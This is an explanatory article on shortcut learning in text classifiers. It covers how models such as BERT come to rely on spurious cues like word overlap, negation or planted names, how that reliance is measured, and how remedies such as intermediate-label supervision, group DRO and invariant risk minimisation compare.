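# Shortcut learning in text classifiers, and whether supervising intermediate labels makes decisions rest on the right evidence

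## Shortcuts, evidence and intermediate labels in a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. Spam filters are text classifiers, as are systems that flag abusive comments, sort reviews by rating or predict a court's ruling from the facts of a case. Many are neural networks that learn from examples. Developers collect texts, attach the correct label to each, and adjust the network until its output matches the labels.

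A text classifier can reach high accuracy while depending on features that have no bearing on the question. A classifier of legal complaints might rely on the letterhead and largely ignore what happened to the person complaining. One proposed remedy is to also train the classifier on intermediate labels, which are annotations that come between the text and the final label, such as which legally relevant facts are present, which passages matter, or what the reasons for the decision are. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether this makes the decision rest on the right evidence.

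### How a classifier learns from final labels

The network's encoder turns the text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A classification layer then turns the vector into a probability for each label. In most current work, the encoder is a language model already trained on a large body of text, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. Developers then train this model further on the labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning.

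Training needs a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.0. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, write the standard objective as a plain average over the *n* training texts:

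average loss = (1/*n*) × sum over all texts of loss(prediction, correct label)

The gradient descent algorithm calculates which small change to each adjustable weight in the encoder and the classification layer would lower this average, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. An end-to-end classifier is a network that learns in this way to map a text to its final label, with no supervised step in between.

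Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same average loss, even if their decisions depend on different words. Averaging also lets good results on common examples hide bad results on rare ones. When Korakakis and colleagues trained BERT in the ordinary way on FDCL18, a collection of tweets labelled for abuse, it scored 81.3% on the whole test set but 35.6% on the minority examples, which run against the usual pattern of their class.

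### Correlations in the data and shortcuts in the model

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between a feature and the label that the intended task does not justify. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) formally defines it as a difference between the probability of the label given the feature and the overall probability of the label. Good evidence also meets this definition. For example, the word "excellent" makes a positive review more likely, but that correlation is not spurious. Deciding whether the task justifies a correlation therefore requires a judgement that cannot be derived from statistics. In legal classification, much of that judgement comes from the law, which specifies the facts that should settle the outcome and are therefore the right evidence.

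A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model actually uses to decide. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) helped popularize the term and describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the problem: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on a test set drawn at random from the same source, so a good score there doesn't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, accuracy fell to chance because the network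 had learned position.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that many papers treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near synonyms. The terms are worth distinguishing, because a spurious correlation is a property of a dataset, whereas a shortcut is a model's reliance on a spuriously correlated feature. Reliance is the degree to which changing a feature of the input changes the model's decision.

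Ravuru and Srivastava show that a model may not rely on a feature that correlates with a label. They searched MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. One pattern they found was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio with its associated label was 10.01, meaning that the odds of the label were about ten times higher when the pattern was present. Yet removing the pattern did not lower the label's probability as would be expected if the model relied on it, either in BERT or in RoBERTa, a similar model trained on about ten times as much text. Of the ten correlated features tested, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, so the two models learned different shortcuts from the same data. An audit of a dataset can therefore identify possible shortcuts,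 but each model must be tested to find out which ones it uses.

### A worked example with 1,000 letters

Suppose a tribunal has ruled on 1,000 letters of complaint, upholding half and rejecting half. Most letters on one firm's letterhead succeeded and most on another's failed, so the letterhead predicts the correct label in 950 cases and the wrong one in 50. The facts described in the letters determine the correct label in all 1,000.

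At the start, the network gives each label a probability of 0.5. For a simple classifier with cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient from each letter is the probability assigned to the wrong label multiplied by how strongly the vector expresses the feature. If the vector expressed the letterhead and the facts equally strongly, the total gradient towards using the letterhead would be 950 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 450, slightly less than the 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 towards using the facts. In practice, a letterhead is the same string in the same place every time, while the facts are spread over several paragraphs in wording that changes from letter to letter. The vector therefore expresses the letterhead strongly and the facts faintly, and the weight on the letterhead grows first.

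A network that uses only the letterhead minimises its average loss by assigning probability 0.95 to the label the letterhead indicates. This reduces the average loss from 0.69 to 0.20 and gives 95% accuracy. Each of the 950 ordinary letters then contributes a gradient of only 0.05, a tenth of its initial value. The total gradient towards using the facts falls from 500 to 950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95, and half of that comes from the 50 exceptions.

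The result now depends on how the network fits those 50 letters. If it can lower its loss on them only by reading the facts, it will slowly learn to do so, and can then use the facts to classify all 1,000 letters. But each of the 50 also contains details that occur nowhere else, such as a surname, a date or a misspelling. A large network can link these details directly to the correct label, which researchers call memorisation. Once it has done so, the exceptions contribute almost no gradient, so training no longer limits the weight on the letterhead and gives the network almost no push to use the facts. Training accuracy is 100%, and accuracy on new letters from the same source is about 95%. On new letters with a misleading letterhead, accuracy can be close to zero, because the memorised details do not appear in them.

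Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated this mechanism with simulated data in which a cue matched the label 90% of the time and a core feature, which was slower to learn, always matched it. Without noise unique to each example, the model learned the cue first, then shifted to the core feature to handle the exceptions, and ended up classifying test examples correctly whether or not the cue matched the label. When the researchers added such noise, the model used it to memorize the exceptions and never shifted to the core feature. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier's answer on new examples follows the cue with a probability that approaches one.

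Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest in size to the letters, in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 simulated examples with 300 input features. One feature determined the label perfectly. A second, ten times larger in scale, matched the label in 90% of cases, and the rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training. On a test set where the second feature matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%, worse than chance, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

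Simulations like these don't show whether real networks store exceptions this way. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) examined an image network that had learned to separate waterbirds from landbirds, where the background usually matches the bird. Switching off at most three of its channels changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points on birds against the "wrong" background, and by no more than 2.15 on the ordinary pictures. They interpret this as memorisation concentrated in a few units. That is plausible, but even with every channel on, the network classified only 47.83% and 69.64% of the two exceptional groups correctly in training, so it had not memorised many of them. The evidence also comes from images rather than text.

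### Conditions that favour shortcuts

A network's reliance on a cue depends on how easily it can extract the cue, as well as on how well the cue predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues tested this by building datasets with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that matched it less often but stood out more in the input. They scored each model by its reliance on the shortcut minus that of a statistically optimal classifier, because an informative cue deserves some weight. When the shortcut was amplified 64-fold and matched the label 85% of the time, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units introduced it, and greater depth increased it. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) cites a 2021 study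 with a similar finding for pre-trained language models, which tended to generalise from whichever features a simple probe could extract most easily.

Scarcity of counter-examples is the condition for shortcut learning with the most direct support in text. Pre-trained models were already known to cope better than others with texts in which a familiar cue misleads. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) deleted from the training data the examples that most clearly contradicted the cue. Most of the pre-trained models fell to near-random accuracy on the misleading texts, as poor as models without pre-training, whereas deleting the same number of examples at random did no such harm. Pre-training had evidently helped the models learn from a few exceptions, but they still needed those exceptions in the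 training data.

Excess capacity, meaning more adjustable weights than are needed to fit the training set, is a more doubtful case. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, a label that correlates with gender. Test error on the worst-served group was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example, although average error fell with size. They explain this by proposing that training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. In the letters example, a classifier that uses the letterhead has 50 letters left to memorise. If the facts were legible in only 900 letters, a classifier that uses the facts would have 100 left, so by this explanation training would favour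 the letterhead. Their simulations fit this account, because size did harm only when the majority was large and the cue was clear compared with the core feature, and it did no harm when the groups were equal in size.

Those networks, however, were trained with a modified loss that gave extra weight to the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that networks of every size did poorly on the worst group when trained with the ordinary average loss. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) studied ordinary training across several image and text models and found that larger ones did no worse on the worst group. Larger pre-trained versions of BERT did better on MNLI. The model in which Puli and colleagues found their shortcut had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples. It had no excess capacity in the usual sense, but its 298 noise features were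 more than enough to fit about 100 exceptions. What matters is probably whether a model can fit the exceptions by accident, and the number of weights is at best a rough guide to that.

### Four ways to use intermediate labels

All the remedies that use intermediate labels add information to training that the final label does not contain. They differ in how they connect that information to the decision.

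The simplest arrangement is an auxiliary head, an extra output layer that predicts the intermediate labels from the same vector as the final label. Training minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = loss(final label) + λ × loss(intermediate labels)

The developer chooses the number λ, which sets how much the intermediate labels count. Training the encoder to express a fact such as "the employer gave no notice" in its vector is meant to make that fact as easy to extract as a letterhead. Tu and colleagues used the same design for a different purpose, sharing one encoder among several datasets with a separate output layer for each, and adding the right datasets improved accuracy on misleading texts. But the final output layer takes the vector as its input, not the predicted intermediate labels, so a network can predict both the intermediate and final labels correctly without using the legal facts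 in its final decision.

A concept bottleneck closes that route. The encoder feeds a layer that predicts the intermediate labels, or concepts, and the final label depends on those predictions alone:

text → predicted concepts → final label

The developer can train both parts together, with the same weighted sum as before as the loss, or train the concept layer first and the final layer afterwards. In principle, the decision uses only the named concepts. However, a predicted concept is a number such as 0.63, and its exact value can carry information about the final label that the true concept does not. This problem is called leakage.

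Highlight supervision uses the words or passages that a person marked as the reason for a label. One common version acts on the network's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to the vectors in the next layer. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, represent the highlight as a mask, with 1 for each marked word and 0 for each other word, and penalise the distance between the mask and the attention weights in the last layer:

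total loss = loss(final label) + loss(attention weights, highlight mask)

At test time the network receives the plain text without highlights. Another version trains an auxiliary head to predict whether a person would mark each word. Kamp and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the attention penalty did better than the auxiliary head, and they suggest that the main task may not have fully used what the shared weights learned from the word-marking task.

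The last method requires a model that generates text. It learns to write out its reasons and then the label, and the loss adds up the cost of every word:

total loss = −sum of log p(next word of the reasons | text, reasons so far) − log p(label | text, reasons)

Since the label comes after the reasons, it can depend on them. But the final term still includes the original text, so a letterhead in that text can determine the label whatever the reasons are. Of the four designs, only the concept bottleneck makes the final label a function of the intermediate predictions. For the other three, an experimenter has to test whether the label depends on them.

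### Four measures of reliance

The most common test is accuracy on a counter-example set, a collection of texts in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built such sets by planting the cue themselves. In a dataset of short comments labelled with one of four emotions, they inserted "honestly" into a third of the amused comments, two thirds of the joyful ones, all of the excited ones and none of the neutral ones. After training on these comments, BERT scored 91.4% on a test set with the same pattern but 20.3% on one with the pattern reversed, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Because the researchers had planted the word, they knew what the cue was and that it was irrelevant.

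To build a test set of natural texts in which a cue misleads, someone must already suspect the cue. Those texts may also be harder for other reasons, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the classifier relies on the cue. If the set has only 50 texts, chance alone can move the score by more than ten points either way. A high score does not prove that the classifier is independent of the cue either. *Think Twice* (2023) examined question-answering models and found that even those trained directly on the datasets that serve as harder tests still relied on biased features more than people do. Better accuracy on new data can come from a different set of shortcuts.

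Testing a model on edited pairs of texts comes closer to measuring reliance as defined. An experimenter takes a text, changes one feature, and compares the model's output on the two versions. The decision should stay the same if the feature is irrelevant, and change as the task requires if the feature is part of the right evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava automated the test for irrelevant features. One language model rewrote each text to remove the suspected cue, a short program confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked that the correct label still applied. They measured the cue's effect as the average drop in the probability of the label associated with it.

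It is hard to change only one thing in a text. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label, but removing a phrase also changes the length, rhythm and neighbouring words. When several cues occurred together, the procedure usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. Null results also need careful interpretation. On film reviews, the method detected no reliance by BERT on any of 13 testable words that correlated with the rating. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct because words of praise are what the task is about. The test itself may also partly produce the result, because an edit that deletes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive has to leave or add some other praise, and the model can respond to that.

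Attributions provide a test that doesn't require the experimenter to alter any texts. Widely used attribution methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients give each word a score that estimates its contribution to the model's output. The experimenter then measures how much the highest-scoring words overlap with the words that people highlighted. A high overlap suggests that the model uses the evidence people use. But the scores are estimates, and different methods can give different results for the same text and model, as Kamp and colleagues note. The highlights also vary, because annotators differ in how much they mark. If a letter states a decisive fact twice, a person may mark one sentence while the model depends on the other.

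Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure what happens to the model's confidence when only part of the text remains. For a given label and a given set of highlighted words:

sufficiency = p(label | whole text) − p(label | highlighted words only)

comprehensiveness = p(label | whole text) − p(label | text without the highlighted words)

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on a whole letter, 0.85 on the highlighted sentences alone and 0.30 on the letter without them. Sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85) and comprehensiveness is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30). Comprehensiveness should be high, but sufficiency should be near zero, because a score near zero means that the highlighted sentences are enough to support the prediction by themselves.

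Both calculations give the model text unlike any it was trained on. Cutting a letter down to its highlighted words often leaves an ungrammatical string, so the change in probability reflects the strangeness of the input as well as the loss of information. Comprehensiveness is also low when the rest of the letter repeats the evidence. Kamp and colleagues tested whether sufficiency identifies highlights that a model can learn from. They expected models to do best on texts with scores near zero, because the highlights in those texts should be the most informative. They mostly found no such relation, or the opposite one, with more correct predictions among the texts with the highest scores. They conclude that the score mainly reflects how the surrounding words interact with the highlight, and they propose calling it "contextual impact" instead.

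### Agreement with people and truth about the model

Two easily confused properties underlie these measures. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with the reasons people would give, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output. For the classifier that relies on letterhead, an attribution that puts all the weight on the letterhead is faithful but implausible, since a lawyer would find it absurd. A fluent paragraph that recites the tribunal's actual grounds is plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier didn't use those grounds.

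Overlap between attributions and human highlights is evidence about the model's reasoning only to the extent that the attributions are faithful. A low score may mean that the model uses the wrong evidence or that the attribution method misreports the right evidence. When an attribution method selects the words, sufficiency and comprehensiveness test whether that method describes the model faithfully. If people select the words instead, the same metrics test how far the model's output depends on what people consider important.

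Supervision makes the confusion worse, because it can raise agreement with human explanations without changing how the model decides. If a network is trained with a loss that penalises gaps between its attention weights and a highlight mask, its attention weights will resemble highlights, so comparing the two afterwards mostly confirms that training worked. A model that learned to write reasons in the style of a judge will do so even in cases that it decides by letterhead. Counter-example sets and edited pairs avoid this problem because they compare the model's decisions across inputs and need no explanation from the model.

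## Sentence pairs: word overlap and negation as shortcuts

Much of what researchers know about shortcuts in text comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because it must be true if the premise is. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. The right evidence is the relation between the two sentences, so a classifier given only one of them should do little better than guess.

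SNLI and MNLI are two large collections of such pairs. SNLI has about 550,000, with premises taken from photo captions. MNLI has about 425,000, with premises from sources that include fiction, letters and telephone calls. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

This way of collecting data left clues to the label in the hypotheses. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words, using the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label.

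The workers had found quick ways to write hypotheses. One contradicted a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks", and words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentences longer. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones or deleted words. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The example with the dogs comes from the instructions for SNLI's workers, and "outdoors" and "animal" are among the words most closely tied to entailment. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Researchers call patterns like these, which come from how people produced the data, annotation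 artifacts.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same check on ten datasets with a neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. The largest relative gains were on the two datasets whose hypotheses people had been asked to write, but a dataset that software had generated from existing annotations also contained clues. On that dataset, the network scored 86.6% from the hypothesis alone, while the best published system, which saw both sentences, scored 80.6%.

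A classifier that reads both sentences might still ignore these clues. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test sets into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one of the MNLI test sets, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts, and the gap fits that conclusion. But 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give, and the hypothesis-only classifier got all of those pairs wrong, so the model must have used the premise much of the time.

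Deleting the easy pairs from the training data may not help. If developers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word appears only in entailments and neutral pairs, so it becomes a clue to those labels instead.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

Some cues depend on comparing the two sentences. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words will get this pair right, but it will wrongly give the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, called this rule the lexical overlap heuristic and studied two narrower versions of it. Under the subsequence heuristic, any unbroken stretch of the premise counts as entailed, so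 "The doctor near the actor danced" is wrongly judged to entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, any complete grammatical unit of the premise counts as entailed, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" is wrongly judged to entail "The artist slept".

Training on MNLI does little to discourage these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support lexical overlap and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can label them correctly by learning negation as a second cue. The other 128 make up about one in 3,000 of the 392,702 training pairs, compared with one exception in 20 in the example of the tribunal letters.

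HANS is a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, made from 30 templates, that tests which rule a model has learned. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. There are two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI. On HANS, it was almost always right when the answer was entailment, but scored far below chance when the answer was non-entailment. It was never right on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where the first sentence does not entail the second. It did better, at 39%, when the premise joined two people with "and" and the hypothesis made one act on the other. Three older models failed in much the same way.

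McCoy and colleagues think BERT could probably distinguish subjects from objects, because an earlier study found that it handled subject-verb agreement well, which requires the same distinction. On their account, BERT had the information, but nothing in MNLI made it relevant. People can also do well on HANS. Three linguists averaged 97%, and although crowd workers scored only 76%, they did equally well on both labels. If they had been following the heuristics, their errors would have been concentrated on one label, as BERT's were.

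Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test in 2026 with three training runs per model. On the pairs where the heuristics mislead, BERT scored 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents. RoBERTa, which was pre-trained on far more text, scored 80.5%, 30.2% and 40.7%. More pre-training largely removed the reliance on lexical overlap, the crudest heuristic, but not on the two narrower ones.

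### UNMASK: from a suspected cue to a tested one

Researchers had to suspect that models relied on word overlap before they could build HANS to test for it. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to automate the search for possible shortcuts and the steps that follow it. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs, with the labels removed, and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false for any pair. One program checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, and another checks whether the hypothesis is more than one and a half times as long as the premise. Because each pattern is a program, the researchers can run it on the whole training set and get the same answer every time.

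A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the programs match their descriptions, GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones, and the system merges near-duplicates. On MNLI this reduced 625 proposals to 172. The system then uses 70% of the sample to look for cues statistically associated with a label, correcting for the large number of tests, and repeats the test on the other 30%. It discards any cue whose odds ratio is below 1.5 in either test. It ranks the rest by the strength of the association, how often the cue occurs and how reliably it predicts the label, and keeps the top ten.

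UNMASK then tests a trained model, starting with real pairs that contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one the cue suggests. It checks whether the model predicts the cue's label unusually often on these pairs. All ten cues passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa. The test on edited pairs is stricter. Removing the cue must lower the probability of its label by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop must be statistically significant.

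BERT relied on nine cues and RoBERTa on six. Of these, shared words had the largest effect. Rewriting a pair so that its sentences shared at most two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15.0 points. Shortening an overlong hypothesis lowered the probability of "neutral" by 11.1 points, and removing negation lowered that of "contradiction" by 7.9. Both models relied on all three cues. The cues that only BERT used were narrower combinations, such as "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis.

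Both models may well use a cue that the test did not detect in either of them, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Removing it lowered the label's probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing negation did. But the test had only 27 pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of that size had about a one in three chance of detecting such an effect.

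In the final stage, the same programs sort the training texts by label and by whether the cue is present. The researchers draw equal numbers from each group and use them to retrain the model in several ways. The best method for BERT on HANS was a form of reweighting, which raised accuracy by 12.58 points, from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa gained 4.08 points. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so before retraining BERT was getting almost all the misleading pairs wrong. Afterward it got 55% of the misleading lexical overlap pairs right, but only 19% of the subsequence pairs and 35% of the constituent pairs.

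Retraining only the last layer left BERT's HANS score unchanged and lowered its MNLI score by 3.4 points. But in tests with edited pairs, it reduced the effect of the cues by 62%, compared with 52% for a reweighting method that did raise the HANS score. Two reasonable measures of reliance therefore give different rankings of the methods. This may be partly because a model that has become less certain about everything also reacts less to an edit.

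Last-layer retraining did much better on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The main cues there are mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, which occur more often in toxic comments. Worst-group accuracy, the usual score, is the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of two labels and eight identities. It rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study using the same method with hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%, so the automatically written programs were a good substitute for the annotators.

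One of the ten cues on CivilComments, the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", had the largest effect of all, 66.8 points for BERT. UNMASK lists it as spurious, although an insult is surely part of what makes a comment toxic. By contrast, Ravuru and Srivastava treat praise in film reviews as proper evidence. When they rebalanced one collection of reviews on eight sentiment cues that they had not found models to rely on, accuracy barely changed, from 92.1% to 91.9%.

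### Actors' names inside GPT-2

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, looked inside a model to see how a cue reaches the output. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify film review excerpts as positive or negative. In the training data, they made one actor's name appear only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The planted names appeared in 0.3% of the reviews, about 72 in all.

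The model correctly classified 77% of the test reviews when they kept their original names. Swapping in the misleading actor cut accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones, an average drop of 33 points. When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that named the misleading actor.

To find which parts of the model were responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran it on a review with the planted name, then again with a random name of the same length. They copied the output of one internal component at a time from the second run into the first and measured the shift in balance between the two labels. In the last layers, a few attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, accounted for most of the effect. An early layer had added learned associations to the name, and these heads used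 the result to shift the output towards a label.

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it stores at the position of the name can reflect only the words up to that point. The influence of the name therefore doesn't depend on what the reviewer writes afterwards. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision, but "vote" might be a better word, since the model adds up contributions from many components and still classified more than half of the positive reviews with the misleading name correctly.

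Two further tests support the account. In the first, the researchers gave the model a review with a random name but inserted the activity that the planted name had produced along this route. This reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. In the second, they switched off the heads, and the average accuracy drop from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. This is direct evidence of a mechanism, but only for one planted cue in one small model. A name is also an unusually compact cue, whereas word overlap has no single position in the text, and these tests don't show that it would pass through a few heads that could be switched off.

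### Remedies that need no intermediate labels

Intermediate labels are meant to train a model to use the right evidence. Other methods try to keep it from relying on shortcuts. They don't require annotations of the right evidence, but they do need other information, mostly about the shortcut.

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, changes what training minimises:

loss = the highest average loss of any group

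For the tribunal letters there would be four groups, one for each combination of letterhead and outcome. The group with the worst result sets the loss, so a good average can no longer make up for errors on the exceptions. This requires someone to know that the letterhead matters and to record it for every training letter.

In last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, developers take a model trained in the ordinary way, freeze its encoder, and refit only the classification layer on data in which the groups are equal in size. The method requires group labels for that data and relies on the assumption that the encoder already represents the right evidence in a form that a single layer can use. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that this assumption is why the method failed on sentence pairs, where the cues are spread across three labels.

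Other methods change the weight of individual examples. Just Train Twice trains a model, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. It needs no group labels, but it depends on the first model's mistakes being mostly exceptions to the shortcut. On CivilComments, BERT made mistakes on only about 3% of the training examples, too few for Ravuru and Srivastava to use the method. Product of experts trains a weak model on the cue alone and reduces the influence of examples that the weak model gets right. Developers must therefore know the cue well enough to build the weak model.

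Korakakis and colleagues compared these methods using BERT on MNLI and on the collection of tweets labelled for abuse. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Method | Needed in advance | MNLI, ordinary test | MNLI, shifted test | Tweets, all | Tweets, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 84.9 | 62.4 | 81.3 | 35.6 |
| Group DRO | Group of every training text | 84.3 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 57.3 |
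| Last-layer retraining | Groups for a balanced set; a good encoder | 84.4 | 72.3 | 76.3 | 56.9 |
| Just Train Twice | A first model that fails on the exceptions | 84.1 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 55.6 |
| Product of experts | A weak model of the cue | 83.8 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 53.1 |

All four methods helped a great deal on the difficult examples. They lowered ordinary accuracy by about a point at most on MNLI, but by between 5 and 12 points on the tweets. Last-layer retraining gained almost ten points on the shifted MNLI test in this comparison, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava found no benefit for BERT on HANS. Its effect may depend on how developers define the groups. Korakakis and colleagues also propose a method that uses a small model's errors to find the exceptions, then mixes the exceptions' vectors into those of ordinary examples with the same label. It scored 75.6% on the shifted MNLI test and 61.2%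 on the minority tweets, without any group labels.

Developers can also use counterfactual augmentation, which adds edited copies of training texts, or new texts, in which the cue no longer predicts the label. McCoy and colleagues tried a version of this, adding 30,000 pairs built on the HANS templates to MNLI. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. To check that BERT had not just memorised the templates, the researchers left some of them out of the training data and tested it on those. BERT handled some of the new types well, but it scored 0% on passive sentences whose correct label was entailment, probably because the added data contained many passives that were not entailments and so taught it a new shortcut.

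Whoever writes the new examples also has to know what to change. Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CURE* that editing words requires a list of the words that act as shortcuts, and misses cues that lie in a topic, such as a link between food and praise. Language models can write the examples, but this takes considerable computing power.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation requires no description of the cue. Developers divide the training data into environments, such as different years or different sources, and penalise the model for relying on anything whose predictive value changes between them. In its usual form the objective is:

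total loss = sum over environments of [average loss + λ × (slope of average loss)²]

The slope measures how fast the loss in that environment would change if all the model's output scores were scaled up or down slightly. Suppose the letterhead predicts the tribunal's ruling in 95% of one year's letters and 75% of the next year's. A model that uses only the letterhead and learns from both years together will give the ruling it predicts a probability of about 0.85. It could lower its loss by being more confident in the first year and less confident in the second, so neither slope is zero and the model is penalized for both years. If the facts predict the ruling equally well every year, a model that uses them can avoid the penalty.

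Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the method's success depends on where a spurious correlation comes from. They created three kinds of correlation and tried each on book reviews, news articles and film plots. In the first, the label determined which meaningless token they inserted into the text. In the second, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the token. In the third, they selected texts so that an existing feature tended to agree with the label, without inserting anything. The correlation differed in strength between the two training environments and was reversed in the test data.

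The method beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The largest gain was on film plots with inserted tokens, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data where the cue still worked, the method lost 2.2 to 11.7 points, as expected if it had stopped relying on an informative cue. A small difference between the environments was often enough to help, and larger differences generally helped more. With no difference, the method behaves like ordinary training because it has nothing to detect.

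Cues with real meaning were harder to remove. Grunenwald and colleagues used biographies in which gender predicted profession, and reversed the link at test time. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. The hardest case was telling attorneys from paralegals, where accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary training relied on gender most when the two professions were similar, presumably because their biographies differed less in other ways.

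They also planted actors' names in film reviews, following Eshuijs and colleagues. Under ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. A mild penalty reduced this drop to 14.6 points and left overall accuracy about the same. A penalty ten times stronger reduced it to 4.9 points, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The 4.9 figure also somewhat understates the name's remaining effect, because opposite effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancel out.

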